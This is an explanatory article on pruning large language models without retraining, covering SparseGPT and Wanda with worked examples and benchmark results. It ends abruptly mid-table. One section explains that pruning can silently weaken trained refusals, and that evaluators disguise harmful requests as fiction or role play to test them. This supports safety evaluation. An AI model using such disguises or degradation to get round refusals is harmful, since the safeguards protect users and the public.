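# Pruning Large Language Models Without Retraining, and What It Does to Their Behaviour

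## What it means to prune a trained language model

Pruning makes a neural network smaller by removing some of its weights, the numbers, set during training, that determine what it computes. Researchers have pruned networks since the 1980s, mostly to save memory, energy and time after training. These savings matter more for large language models, the systems behind chatbots. They produce text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and computing each token uses billions of weights. A model with 175 billion weights takes up at least 320 gigabytes and needs five large graphics processors just to hold it (Frantar and Alistarh, 2023, *SparseGPT*). Post-training pruning removes weights from a finished model, called the dense model, without training it again.

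Besides training a chatbot to predict text, developers usually train it to decline certain requests and avoid certain stereotypes. Pruning may weaken these learned behaviours without lowering the model's test scores, so the behaviours need separate checks.

### Masks and patterns

A language model has attention layers, which carry information between tokens, and MLP layers, which process each token on its own. The linear layers inside them hold around 99% of the model's weights, according to Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023) in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*. A linear layer multiplies a list of numbers, its input activations, by a table of weights, the matrix W. To compute each output number, it multiplies every input by the matching weight in one row of W and adds up the products.

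To prune a layer, multiply W entry by entry by a mask M, a table of the same shape with a 1 for every weight to keep and a 0 for every weight to remove. The usual notation is M ⊙ W. Sparsity is the share of weights set to zero, so 50% sparsity means half of them. The zeros can fall in different patterns. Here are three ways to halve a matrix with two rows and four columns, in each case giving up the smallest weights that the pattern allows:

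| Pattern | Row 1 | Row 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Dense | 0.9, −0.8, 0.7, 0.1 | 0.2, 0.6, −0.3, 0.05 |
| Unstructured, 50% | 0.9, −0.8, 0.7, 0 | 0, 0.6, 0, 0 |
| 2:4 | 0.9, −0.8, 0, 0 | 0, 0.6, −0.3, 0 |
| Structured | 0.9, −0.8, 0.7, 0.1 | (gone) |

Unstructured pruning can remove individual weights anywhere, so row 1 keeps three and row 2 keeps one. Under 2:4 sparsity, at most two weights in each group of four neighbours can be non-zero, so the 0.7 is removed while the much smaller −0.3, in another group, stays. Structured pruning removes whole parts, such as a row here, which is one neuron, or an entire layer in other cases.

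Unstructured pruning does the least damage for a given number of zeros, but graphics chips work on large regular blocks of numbers and gain little from scattered zeros. Mishra, Albericio Latorre and colleagues (2021) reviewed earlier work in *Accelerating Sparse Deep Neural Networks* and found that speed gains were negligible and sometimes negative, even with 95% of the weights removed. Their employer, the chip maker NVIDIA, built support for 2:4 sparsity into its chips as a compromise. These chips store the two remaining weights in each group of four, plus two bits for the position of each, so four 16-bit weights shrink from 64 bits to 36. They also skip the multiplications by zero, which can double the speed. Some AMD and Meta chips now support the pattern too, but Lee, Hwang and Rajbhandari (2026), in *SpenseGPT*, measured speed gains only when the chip had many tokens to process at once.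 With few tokens, the sparse model sometimes ran slower than the dense one.

Pruning is cruder than quantisation, which keeps every weight but stores it less precisely. *Compression Trinity* (Mozaffari, 2026) compared the two on LLaMA-2-7B, an open model from Meta with 7 billion weights. Cutting each weight from 16 bits to 4 reduced the model to a quarter of its size and lowered its average accuracy from 54.61% to 53.63%. The best of five 2:4 pruning methods only halved its size and lowered accuracy to 48.62%. The case for pruning is that it saves computation and can be combined with quantisation for greater savings than either achieves alone.

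### Why older methods retrained, and what replaced it

Pruning used to come between two rounds of training. In *Learning both Weights and Connections for Efficient Neural Networks*, Han, Tran and colleagues (2015) trained an image classifier, deleted every weight below a threshold, and then trained the remaining weights further to compensate. This reduced AlexNet from 61 million weights to 6.7 million with no loss of accuracy. The retraining took 173 hours, compared with 75 for the original training. Mishra and colleagues (2021) prune once to the 2:4 pattern and then repeat the whole original training run with the same settings, which roughly doubles the amount of training.

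Retraining AlexNet took about a week of computing. Training a large language model is enormously expensive, and few people who want a cheaper copy could afford to repeat it. Lighter kinds of retraining are slow as well. In *A Free Lunch in LLM Compression*, Wagner, Roux and colleagues (2025) pruned an 8-billion-weight model in three minutes, but fine-tuning it afterwards took 19 hours, even with a method that trains only small add-on matrices. Fine-tuning a 7-billion-weight Qwen model took 196 hours. They also recovered as much quality as fine-tuning did in about an hour and a half, by adjusting one block of layers at a time until its outputs resembled those of the dense model. Skipping retraining therefore saves time and money, but it may not be the best choice for someone who can spare a few hours.

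Methods that skip retraining rely on a calibration set, a small sample of text that they run through the model to measure the activations reaching each layer. Frantar and Alistarh used 128 passages of 2,048 tokens, about 262,000 tokens in all, from C4, a public collection of web pages. They chose generic text so that the calibration set would contain nothing resembling the tests. Sun and colleagues used the same passages, and C4 became a standard choice.

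The choice of calibration text affects the result of pruning. *Think Before You Prune* (2025) cites evidence that generic text can make a method's estimates of which weights matter badly wrong. *Rethinking Calibration for High-Sparsity LLM Pruning* (2026) compared fifteen sources of calibration text. Text that the model predicted poorly tended to preserve general abilities better, but mathematics and coding worse. Earlier comparisons reported that the choice of text hardly mattered because they averaged over all the tests, which hid this trade-off.

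### The layer-wise objective and the simplest rule

Put the calibration activations for one layer into a matrix X, with one column per token. The dense layer outputs WX and the pruned layer outputs (M ⊙ W)X. The task is to find the mask, among all those with the required number of zeros, that minimises

‖WX − (M ⊙ W)X‖²

The reconstruction error is the sum of the squared differences between the entries of the two outputs. Some methods also change the surviving weights, in which case the adjusted matrix replaces W in the second term. The method treats each layer as a separate problem and puts the pruned layers back together at the end.

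An exact search is infeasible even for one layer. There are more than 10^1200 ways to remove half the weights from a single row of 4,096, and Frantar and Alistarh note that choosing the mask and the adjusted weights jointly is NP-hard. Practical methods instead give each weight an importance score and remove the lowest-scoring ones.

The simplest score is the weight's size, ignoring its sign. Magnitude pruning, the rule that Han and colleagues used, deletes the smallest weights in each layer or in the whole network, and it needs no calibration text. Treating small weights as the least important is reasonable when the inputs are all of similar size. Suppose an output depends on two inputs, with weights 0.2 and 0.6. If both inputs equal 1, deleting the smaller weight changes the output by 0.2, while deleting the larger one would change it by 0.6, so magnitude pruning makes the smaller change.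 If the first input is 10 instead, the smaller weight contributes 2 to the output and the larger one still contributes 0.6, but magnitude pruning still deletes the smaller weight.

Magnitude pruning removes the smallest weights without considering their inputs. Sun and colleagues argue that a small weight can still matter if its input is large. This happens in language models. Once a model reaches roughly 6 billion weights, a few of its activations are about a hundred times larger than the rest. Magnitude pruning could remove half of AlexNet's connections without retraining and without losing accuracy, but it collapses on very large language models. Its successors, SparseGPT and Wanda, both take the inputs into account.

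### Three kinds of test

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts held-out text, so lower is better. It is e raised to the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. A perplexity of 10 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens.

In a multiple-choice test, the tester usually computes the probability the model assigns to each listed answer and counts the most probable one as the model's choice, so the model writes nothing. In a generated-answer test, the model writes the answer one token at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next.

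Most pruning papers rely on perplexity and multiple-choice tests, and the results can be misleading. When Sun and colleagues pruned LLaMA-2-70B to the 2:4 pattern, SparseGPT and Wanda performed about equally well, with average accuracies of 63.89% and 64.14%, against 67.08% for the dense model. Lee and colleagues removed half the weights in the MLP layers of a newer model, Qwen3-32B, and had it write out solutions to problems from AIME, a demanding school mathematics competition. The dense model scored 75.56, the model pruned with SparseGPT 68.89, and the one pruned with Wanda 6.67. The models and calibration texts differ, so this is not a controlled comparison, but the first result gives no reason to expect the second.

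He, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying When Pruning Works via Representation Hierarchies*, tested the same pruned models on multiple-choice questions and on tasks that required generated answers. Removing eight attention layers from Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small open chat model, raised its multiple-choice average from 69.3 to 69.8 but lowered its average on generated answers from 22.3 to 13.2. Without eight of its MLP layers, it scored 64.3 on multiple choice but only 0.8 on generated answers. A Qwen model pruned the same way, given a simple arithmetic problem about hair clips, trailed off into "the second or your and your a year and your and your".

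One explanation for why pruning can harm a model's writing more than its multiple-choice answers starts with how the model computes probabilities. It gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score, then turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which exponentiates them. Pruning changes the scores only slightly, but the exponential magnifies the change. To a good approximation, the gap between the old and new probabilities (their KL divergence) equals the variance of the score errors divided by 2T², where T is the temperature, a setting that controls how random the output is. A multiple-choice test compares only a handful of options, and pruning often leaves their order unchanged. Writing draws on the whole vocabulary over many steps, and one wrong token makes errors more likely in all the later ones.

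Wen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Benchmark Illusion*, gave the model Qwen3-8B the same reading questions as multiple choice and as questions requiring a written answer, before and after Wanda removed half its weights. Of the questions that the dense model had got right both ways, the pruned model still picked the right option but failed to write the answer for 12% in English and 39% in Swahili. In these cases, the first token of the right answer had typically dropped from first place to third or fourth, so greedy decoding, which always takes the top token, missed it. When the model sampled ten answers at random, at least one was right almost as often as before pruning, 56.3% of the time compared with 57.0%.

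The scoring exaggerates some of this loss. Asked when the Azores were discovered, the dense model wrote "Around 1427" and the pruned one wrote "the 15th century", which is vaguer but true. The pruned model's answer was marked wrong because the scoring looks for the reference answer in the text. The smaller Qwen3 models also don't fit the pattern, since they lost as much on multiple choice as on written answers. *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (2026) found that removing a single layer can sharply reduce scores in mathematics and coding while summaries stay largely stable. A summary can tolerate a slightly different word, which would often make a calculation wrong.

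### Refusal, and what the objective leaves out

A language model that has only been pretrained on large amounts of text does not consistently refuse any kind of request. To teach it to refuse, developers collect harmful requests, pair each with a suitable refusal, and train the model to reproduce those refusals. They usually follow this with preference training, in which people or another model compare pairs of answers and the training makes the preferred kind more likely. These stages typically adjust the same matrices that encode the model's grammar and factual knowledge, so there is no separate refusal component that a pruning method could leave alone.

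To measure refusal, testers send the model a list of harmful requests and classify each reply as a refusal or not, either by searching for phrases such as "I cannot" or by asking another model to judge. The refusal rate is the share of requests the model refuses, and the attack success rate is the remaining share. Testers often disguise the requests, for instance as fiction or role play, to see whether the model still refuses.

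Both numbers can mislead when the model has been pruned. A phrase search counts gibberish as a failure to refuse, so a model too damaged to help anyone can look dangerous. A model that declines everything gets a perfect refusal rate, so a careful test also includes harmless requests. Pruning may also affect refusals directly, because the model has to generate them like any other text. If pruning can push the first word of a correct answer down to third place, it could do the same to the first word of a refusal, and perplexity on web text would barely change.

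The layer-wise objective contains the weights, the mask and the activations from the calibration text, but no term for anything the model was trained to do or to decline, so it does not protect those behaviours. If the calibration text includes no harmful requests, removing a weight that matters only for such requests adds almost nothing to the reconstruction error, and a method that follows the objective will remove it early. However, a layer whose outputs stayed the same for every possible input would preserve all behaviour, including refusals, and a mask that works well on varied text may come close to that on other text too. Only experiments on pruned models can show how close it comes for harmful requests.

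## SparseGPT: removing weights and adjusting the rest

Magnitude pruning deletes a weight and leaves the others unchanged. SparseGPT also adjusts the remaining weights to make up for part of what the layer has lost. The mathematics behind it dates from around 1990, when researchers worked with networks of a few thousand weights.

### Optimal Brain Damage and Optimal Brain Surgeon

In *Optimal Brain Damage*, Le Cun, Denker and Solla (1989) defined the importance of a weight as the increase in training error that deleting it would cause. Measuring this directly for every weight would have taken far too long, so they estimated it from the shape of the error around the trained weights. Training ends at a low point, where the slope is zero, so a small change to the weights raises the error only through the curvature of the error. The Hessian, H, is the table of these curvatures, with one entry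 for every pair of weights. Diagonal entries measure how sharply the error rises when a single weight changes, and off-diagonal entries measure how much the effects of changing two weights reinforce or cancel each other.

Their network read handwritten digits and had 2,578 adjustable weights, so its Hessian had about 6.5 million entries, more than they could easily compute. They kept only the diagonal and gave weight k the score h_kk · w_k² / 2, where h_kk is that weight's curvature. A small weight therefore outranks a large one if the error is much more sensitive to it. The predicted rise in error matched the actual rise for up to about 800 deletions, or 30% of the network. When they retrained the network afterwards, they could delete about 1,500 weights, or 60%, with almost no loss.

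Keeping only the diagonal of the Hessian means assuming that deleting two weights together does exactly as much damage as the two separate deletions added up. Hassibi and Stork (1993), in *Second order derivatives for network pruning*, found that this assumption failed in every problem they looked at, because many off-diagonal entries were as large as the diagonal ones. Their method, Optimal Brain Surgeon, uses the whole Hessian and, instead of retraining, applies a formula to adjust all the other weights after each deletion.

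They tried it on a network of nine weights that computes XOR, a function that is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. Magnitude pruning and Optimal Brain Damage each deleted a weight the network needed, and further training never brought the error back to zero. Optimal Brain Surgeon deleted a different weight and adjusted the other eight, and the network still made no errors. On three benchmark logic problems, Optimal Brain Surgeon cut networks of 58, 39 and 39 weights to 14, 15 and 4 respectively, with no loss of accuracy.

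### The error and the correction

SparseGPT applies the same formulas to one layer at a time, with the reconstruction error in place of the training error. Take a single row of the layer's matrix, w, which turns the layer's inputs into one output number. With the calibration activations in X, the Hessian is

H = XXᵀ

Each diagonal entry of H is the sum of one input's squared values over the calibration tokens. Each off-diagonal entry is the sum of the products of two inputs over those tokens, which is large when both inputs tend to be large on the same tokens. H does not depend on the weights, so it is the same for every row of the layer's weight matrix.

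If we remove weight m and adjust the others as well as possible, the reconstruction error rises by

w_m² / [H⁻¹]_mm

where H⁻¹ is the inverse of H and [H⁻¹]_mm is the m-th entry on its diagonal. To make the adjustment, add this to the row:

−(w_m / [H⁻¹]_mm) × (column m of H⁻¹)

The correction sets w_m to zero and shifts the other weights to compensate. These formulas are exact here because the reconstruction error of one linear layer is a quadratic function of its weights. They are only approximate for a whole network, whose training error is not perfectly quadratic. The ½ in the older formulas drops out because the true second derivatives of the reconstruction error are 2XXᵀ.

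Suppose a row has the weights 1 and 1.2, and the calibration set has just two tokens. On the first token the inputs are 2 and 1, and on the second they are 0 and 1. Then

H = [[4, 2], [2, 2]] and H⁻¹ = [[0.5, −0.5], [−0.5, 1]]

| Change to the row | Weights | Outputs on the two tokens | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (dense) | (1, 1.2) | 3.2 and 1.2 | 0 |
| Remove the smaller weight | (0, 1.2) | 1.2 and 1.2 | 4 |
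| Remove the smaller weight and correct | (0, 2.2) | 2.2 and 2.2 | 2 |
| Remove the larger weight | (1, 0) | 2 and 0 | 2.88 |
| Remove the larger weight and correct | (1.6, 0) | 3.2 and 0 | 1.44 |

Removing the larger weight gives an error of 1.2² / 1 = 1.44, and the correction is −1.2 × (−0.5, 1) = (0.6, −1.2), which leaves (1.6, 0). Removing the smaller weight gives an error of 1² / 0.5 = 2. Magnitude pruning removes the smaller weight, which is the wrong choice with or without a correction. The correction works on the first token because both inputs are active, so increasing the first weight can make up for the missing second one. On the second token the first input is zero, so adjusting the first weight can't help.

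The correction relies on the inputs varying together as they did in the calibration text. Suppose the pruned row later receives a token with inputs 2 and 0, a combination absent from the calibration set. The dense row would output 2, and so would a row that had only lost its larger weight, but the corrected row outputs 3.2, so the adjustment introduces an error that plain deletion would have avoided. Fitting the surviving weights to web text could similarly disturb a model's response to a kind of request that web text seldom contains.

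### Why the exact solution is too slow

Once the mask is fixed, finding the best values for the surviving weights in a row is an ordinary least-squares problem. Solving it means inverting the part of H that belongs to the surviving inputs, which takes time that grows with the cube of the number of those inputs. Each row normally keeps a different set of weights, so each row needs its own inverse. Inverting H once and then deleting rows and columns from the result gives the wrong answer. A layer has roughly as many rows as inputs, so the total time grows with the fourth power of the hidden size, which is the number of values the model carries for each token.

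Giving every row the same mask would solve the speed problem, because all the rows could then share a single inverse. But it would also remove entire columns, and this kind of structured pruning does more damage than pruning weights individually.

Before SparseGPT, the fastest accurate method was AdaPrune, which removes the weights smallest in magnitude and then adjusts the rest by gradient descent. Frantar and Alistarh needed 4.3 hours to prune a model of 1.3 billion weights with it, and estimated several hundred hours for one of 175 billion. Removing half of the smaller model's weights raised its perplexity from 14.62 to 32.52 with AdaPrune, but only to 17.46 with SparseGPT.

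### One sequence of inverses for every row

SparseGPT saves computation by adjusting only some of the surviving weights. It works through the matrix from left to right, and when it removes a weight, it corrects only the weights further to the right. The correction at the first column uses the inverse Hessian for all the inputs, the correction at the second uses the inverse for all the inputs except the first, and so on. The inverse at each column is therefore the same for every row, regardless of which weights have already been removed from that row.

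For each layer, the procedure runs as follows:

1. Run the calibration text through the model, with all earlier layers already pruned, and compute H = XXᵀ. Add 1% of the average diagonal value to each diagonal entry, which keeps the inversion numerically stable.
2. Invert H.
3. Go to the leftmost column that is still open. In each row whose mask removes the weight there, set it to zero and correct the weights to its right. In the other rows, keep the weight at its current value.
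4. Close the column, so that no later correction can change it. Compute the inverse for the remaining inputs from the current inverse, and return to step 3.

Computing each new inverse from the last takes one step of Gaussian elimination, the standard method for solving simultaneous equations. The time for a step grows with the square of the number of inputs, so the whole sequence takes about as long as one extra inversion. The total time for a layer therefore grows with the cube of the hidden size instead of the fourth power. At a hidden size of 4,096, this cuts the time by a factor of roughly 4,000.

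The shortcut loses some of the compensation, because a weight near the right-hand edge has few neighbours left that can still be adjusted. Frantar and Alistarh compared SparseGPT with the exact solution on a model of 2.7 billion weights, using the same masks. SparseGPT's reconstruction error was about 20% higher on average, but only about 10% higher in some of the MLP layers, which have many more inputs.

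The order in which columns are pruned also matters. Frantar and Alistarh kept the model's original order, reasoning that it is usually arbitrary. *ROSE* (2026) starts with the columns where pruning causes the largest errors, while many weights are still free to compensate. This reduced the reconstruction error at every sparsity tested, while starting with the smallest errors increased it. Lee and colleagues left a quarter of the neurons in each MLP layer dense and put the corresponding columns at the far right of the layer's last matrix, where they could absorb corrections from all the others. Qwen3-32B then scored 73.33 on the AIME problems, up from 68.89 with every neuron pruned, though some of that gain comes from removing fewer weights.

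### How much the correction is worth

SparseGPT's solution is approximate, but solving the layer-wise problem more precisely has not brought pruned models much closer to their dense originals. *OPTIMA* (Mozaffari, Kushnir and colleagues, 2025) took SparseGPT's masks and solved for the surviving weights almost exactly, wherever its solver converged. On Llama-3.1-8B this took 40 hours, compared with minutes for SparseGPT, and the average accuracy on six multiple-choice tests was 57.02% with both methods. On four smaller models, the more precise solution gained between 0.4 and 1.2 percentage points. In some cases, a lower reconstruction error went with lower accuracy.

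The same experiments show how much of the damage a correction can repair at all. For one comparison, Mozaffari and colleagues used a single mask on Llama-3.2-3B and either left the surviving weights alone or corrected them:

| Sparsity | Dense | Deletion only | Deletion and near-exact correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 57.95% | 49.82% | 52.48% |
| 60% | 57.95% | 40.88% | 45.35% |

Adjusting the surviving weights recovered about a third of the lost accuracy at 50% sparsity and about a quarter at 60%. The rest of the loss remained even with the best available values for those weights.

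A correction helps most when the choice of what to remove was poor. Wang, Fan and colleagues (2024), in *Reconstruct the Pruned Model without Any Retraining*, used the same idea for structured pruning, approximating each removed part as a weighted sum of the parts that remain. They removed half the parameters of BERT, a small language model for classifying text and answering questions about it, and then applied the correction. With one rule for choosing the parts, BERT's average score fell from 87.53 to 57.00, and the correction raised it to 78.44. With a better rule, the score fell only to 80.47, and the correction raised it to 85.71.

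### Choosing the mask in blocks

SparseGPT chooses the mask as it works through the columns, although the description so far has treated it as given. Each correction changes the weights to the right, so a weight that looked unimportant at the start may compensate for several removed weights by the time SparseGPT reaches its column. A mask fixed in advance would not account for these changes.

Choosing the mask one column at a time would take account of every correction, but it would force the same sparsity on every column, even though the columns for a language model's few very large inputs need to keep more of their weights. Ranking by w_m² / [H⁻¹]_mm would also be the same as ranking by magnitude, because [H⁻¹]_mm is the same for every row within a column.

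Frantar and Alistarh settled on blocks of 128 columns. At the start of each block, SparseGPT scores all the weights in it with the error formula and marks the lowest-scoring ones for removal (the lowest-scoring half if the target is 50%). One column can lose most of its weights and another almost none, as long as the block meets the target. SparseGPT then works through the block column by column, making corrections, and chooses the mask for the next block from the updated weights. In tests on the model with 2.7 billion weights, blocks of a few hundred columns worked about equally well. Single columns and blocks of 4,096 columns or more did much worse.

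For 2:4 sparsity, the blocks shrink to four columns. In each row, SparseGPT removes whichever two of the four weights have the lowest error scores, makes the corrections, and moves on to the next four. This guarantees the pattern the chips need, but SparseGPT can no longer remove more weights from one group and fewer from another.

### Results on OPT-175B and BLOOM-176B

The largest language models with public weights at the time were OPT-175B, from Meta, and BLOOM-176B, from an international research collaboration. Frantar and Alistarh pruned each in under 4.5 hours on a single graphics processor. One processor was enough because SparseGPT needs only one layer in memory at a time.

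Pruning OPT-175B to 50% sparsity with SparseGPT slightly improved its perplexity on a collection of Wikipedia articles, from 8.35 to 8.21. Perplexity got slightly worse on two other collections, so pruning did not really improve the model. Its average on five standard tests was 70.29% before pruning, 70.52% after, and 69.11% with the 2:4 pattern. Magnitude pruning to 50% reduced the average to 31.10%, close to guessing, and raised perplexity to about 43,000.

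SparseGPT could remove up to 60% of OPT-175B's weights, more than 100 billion, before perplexity rose noticeably. Magnitude pruning could remove only 10%, and the model's performance collapsed beyond 30%. BLOOM-176B tolerated magnitude pruning of up to about 30% of its weights, but SparseGPT could remove 50% with similar damage. In both models, the later layers were the most sensitive to pruning. When Frantar and Alistarh pruned only two thirds of the layers to the 2:4 pattern, they got the best results by leaving the last third dense.

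Pruning also combined well with quantisation. Storing half the weights at 4 bits each, plus a record of which ones they are, takes as much memory as storing all the weights at 3 bits. OPT-175B had a lower perplexity in the pruned 4-bit form (8.29) than in the unpruned 3-bit form (8.68). Ordinary processors, unlike graphics chips, can benefit from scattered zeros. At 50% sparsity, the model with 2.7 billion weights ran 1.82 times as fast on an ordinary processor as it did unpruned.

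These results are for moderate sparsity. At 90% sparsity, *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) reports an average accuracy of 32% for a Qwen3 model pruned with SparseGPT, which is no better than guessing on those tests. *Prune Gradually, Adapt Sparsely* (2026) reviews earlier comparisons in which pruning all at once worked better for removing a small share of the weights, while alternating between pruning and retraining worked better for removing a large share.

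### Do larger models prune more easily?

Frantar and Alistarh pruned the whole OPT family, from 125 million to 175 billion weights, and found that the larger models suffered less. The perplexities below are for the Wikipedia text:

| OPT model | Dense | SparseGPT, 50% | SparseGPT, 2:4 | Magnitude, 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.7 billion | 12.47 | 13.48 | 17.18 | 265 |
| 6.7 billion | 10.86 | 11.55 | 14.20 | 969 |
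| 13 billion | 10.13 | 11.17 | 12.96 | 12,000 |
| 30 billion | 9.56 | 9.79 | 10.90 | 168 |
| 66 billion | 9.34 | 9.32 | 10.09 | 4,200 |
| 175 billion | 8.35 | 8.21 | 8.74 | 43,000 |

At 50% sparsity, SparseGPT raised the smallest OPT model's perplexity by a third, from 27.66 to 36.85, but the perplexity of the two largest models did not rise. Magnitude pruning ruined models of every size and generally harmed the larger ones more. Frantar and Alistarh guessed that SparseGPT harms large models less because they have more weights than they need, but left the question open.

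Newer models follow the trend less neatly. Mozaffari and colleagues pruned two more recent families with SparseGPT and averaged the accuracy over their six tests. Guessing would score about 33% on these, so a small model that starts at 48% has little to lose. The last two columns therefore give the share of the accuracy above guessing that survived:

| Model | Dense | 50% sparsity | 60% sparsity | Share kept at 50% | Share kept at 60% |
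|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 48.48 | 41.93 | 37.29 | 57% | 26% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 57.84 | 51.12 | 44.20 | 73% | 44% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 60.53 | 54.70 | 49.70 | 79% | 60% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 64.23 | 60.73 | 56.43 | 89% | 75% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 67.75 | 64.53 | 60.31 | 91% | 78% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 49.09 | 42.35 | 36.64 | 57% | 21% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 57.95 | 50.20 | 43.78 | 69% | 42% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 63.89 | 57.02 | 48.96 | 78% | 51% |

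By this measure, pruning still harms larger models less in both families. In percentage points, this is true only of the Qwen models, since all three Llama models lose about 7 or 8 points at 50% sparsity.

The damage from pruning differs more between old and new models than between sizes. Removing half the weights raised the perplexity of OPT-6.7B by 6% and that of Llama-3.1-8B by 59%, from 5.84 to 9.30. One likely reason is that newer models are trained on far more text and so make fuller use of each weight. Llama 3 8B was trained on 15 trillion tokens, which is seven times as many as Llama 2 and nearly 1,900 per weight. When *GPTailor* (2025) removed 9 of Llama 3 8B's 32 layers, the model kept less of its performance than Llama-2-7B had. But Llama 3 also has a different design and vocabulary, so the amount of training text may not fully explain the difference.

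Most work on structured pruning finds that larger models withstand it better. *Deterministic Differentiable Structured Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) removed half of each of two Qwen3 models. On standard tests, the 32-billion-weight model fell from 72.12% to 66.48%, and the 4-billion-weight model fell from 65.38% to 47.63%. *COMPACT* (2025) found that removing channels inside the MLP layers works better on larger models. The exception is *Your Transformer Is Secretly Elastic* (2026), which studied models that turn text into numerical summaries for search. It found that model family mattered more than size, and that larger Qwen3 models were not consistently easier to prune.

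Large models can still do much worse on harder tests after pruning. Lee and colleagues also gave Qwen3-32B and Seed-OSS-36B, a model from ByteDance, a programming test before and after the same SparseGPT pruning. Qwen3-32B's score fell from 60.19 to 43.05, and Seed-OSS-36B's fell from 60.95 to 44.00. On a test of following explicit instructions, such as a required format or length, Qwen3-32B dropped from 85.46 to 75.42, while Seed-OSS-36B barely changed. Developers train models to follow instructions after pretraining, so a behaviour added at that stage survived the same pruning method better in one of these models than in the other, despite their similar size.

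A large model may even cope worse with damage to one specific ability. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) gave models sentences in which Mary and John go to a store and John hands someone a drink, so the next word should be "Mary". A small set of attention heads, which are parallel units within an attention layer, looks up the right name. Gupta and colleagues switched off enough of these heads to reduce the difference between the raw scores of the right and wrong names by 0.5. In a model with 410 million weights, the rest of the network made up for the whole loss, but in a model from the same family with 12 billion weights, about three quarters of the loss reached the output.

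Part of the reason is that other heads in the small model normally lower the right name's score. When the signal for that name weakens, they lower it less, which cancels much of the damage. The larger model has less of this suppression to begin with, so reducing it offsets less of the damage.

Gupta and colleagues also removed half of all the attention heads at random, and the model's ability to compensate showed no steady trend with size. It declined with size only for "unlucky" selections, chosen because they removed many of the name-finding heads. The experiment covers one narrow task and removes whole heads, which is much coarser than SparseGPT's pruning. Still, it gives a reason to test each behaviour separately in large models, because a model that performs well on average after pruning could get much worse at a behaviour that depends on a few components.

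## Wanda: weight size times input size

Wanda (short for "weights and activations") is a simpler alternative to SparseGPT that Sun and colleagues proposed later in 2023. It multiplies the size of each weight by the size of its input, removes the weights with the smallest products, and leaves the others unchanged. SparseGPT, by contrast, inverts a Hessian for every layer and adjusts the surviving weights after each removal.

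### Outlier features

Wanda takes the inputs into account because a few activations in larger language models are about a hundred times larger than the rest. Tim Dettmers and colleagues reported these outlier features in 2022 and found that they mostly occur in a handful of input dimensions. Setting these outliers to zero makes the model's predictions much worse.

All the weights in one column of a layer's matrix multiply the same input, so even small weights can contribute a lot to the output if their column multiplies an outlier. Magnitude pruning deletes most of these small weights. When Sun and colleagues used it to remove 20% of the weights of OPT-13B, the model's perplexity rose from 10.13 to about 9,000. When they removed 20% with Wanda, the perplexity was 10.07.

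Outliers this large can't be the whole explanation, because magnitude pruning also ruins models too small to have them. At 50% sparsity, it raised the perplexity of an OPT model with 125 million weights from 27.66 to about 7,000, while Wanda raised it to 38.96. Even in small models, the inputs apparently differ enough in size that a score based on weight size alone fails.

### The score and its derivation

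Wanda gives the weight that connects input j to output i the score

|W_ij| × ‖X_j‖₂

The second factor is the L2 norm of input j, which is the square root of the sum of its squared values over all calibration tokens. Sun and colleagues tried other measures of size, such as the largest value, and found that the L2 norm tended to work best.

The score is a simplified version of SparseGPT's, which is W_ij² / [H⁻¹]_jj. Suppose we keep only the diagonal of the Hessian H and set everything else to zero. To invert a diagonal matrix, we just invert each entry, and the j-th diagonal entry of H is ‖X_j‖₂². So [H⁻¹]_jj becomes 1 / ‖X_j‖₂², and SparseGPT's score becomes

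W_ij² × ‖X_j‖₂² = (|W_ij| × ‖X_j‖₂)²

This is Wanda's score squared, and squaring doesn't change the ranking. Optimal Brain Damage used the same simplification in 1989, but applied it to the training error of a whole network instead of the output of one layer.

The squared score is the reconstruction error from deleting one weight and leaving the others unchanged. In the two-weight example from the previous section, the weights were 1 and 1.2 and the diagonal of H was (4, 2). The squared scores are 1² × 4 = 4 and 1.2² × 2 = 2.88, the same as the errors for deletion without correction. Wanda's scores ignore how deletions interact. If two inputs tend to be large on the same tokens, deleting both weights can cause more error than the sum of their squared scores, or less if the weights have opposite signs.

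To prune a layer, Wanda runs the calibration text through it, computes the norm of each input and scores every weight. At 50% sparsity, it then sets the lowest-scoring half of each row to zero. The pruned layer's outputs become the next layer's inputs, so Wanda needs only one pass through the model. For the 2:4 pattern, it removes the two lowest-scoring weights in each group of four adjacent weights within a row.

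### A worked example

Take a layer with four inputs and two outputs. The second input is an outlier.

| | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Input 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input norm | 1 | 10 | 2 | 1 |
| Row 1, weights | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Row 1, scores | 0.9 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Row 2, weights | 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.1 | 0.25 |
| Row 2, scores | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.25 |

The next table shows what remains at 50% sparsity. The errors are calculated by assuming that the off-diagonal entries of H are zero, so the squared scores of the deleted weights can be summed.

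| Rule | Row 1 | Row 2 | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magnitude | 0.9, 0, 0.5, 0 | 0.3, 0, 0, 0.25 | 4.21 |
| Wanda, within each row | 0, 0.2, 0.5, 0 | 0.3, 0.04, 0, 0 | 0.92 |
| Wanda, across the layer | 0.9, 0.2, 0.5, 0 | 0, 0.04, 0, 0 | 0.20 |

Magnitude pruning removes both weights on the outlier input. Wanda keeps them and removes the 0.9 weight, the largest in the layer, because its input is small.

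If Wanda compared scores across the whole layer, it would remove one weight from the first row and three from the second. This gives the smallest total error, but almost all of that error falls on the second output. The squared scores in row 2 add up to 0.35, and the three deletions remove 0.19 of that, or 55%. Wanda compares scores within each row instead, so the second output loses 29% and the first 14%.

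By the layer-wise objective, then, comparing across the layer should be better. Sun and colleagues found the opposite. They pruned LLaMA-7B to 50% sparsity with three scores and several ways of grouping the weights, without correcting the survivors. These are the perplexities for three of the groupings:

| Score | Across the layer | Within each row | Within each column |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magnitude | 17.29 | 13.41 | 8.86 |
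| SparseGPT's score | 7.91 | 7.41 | 8.86 |
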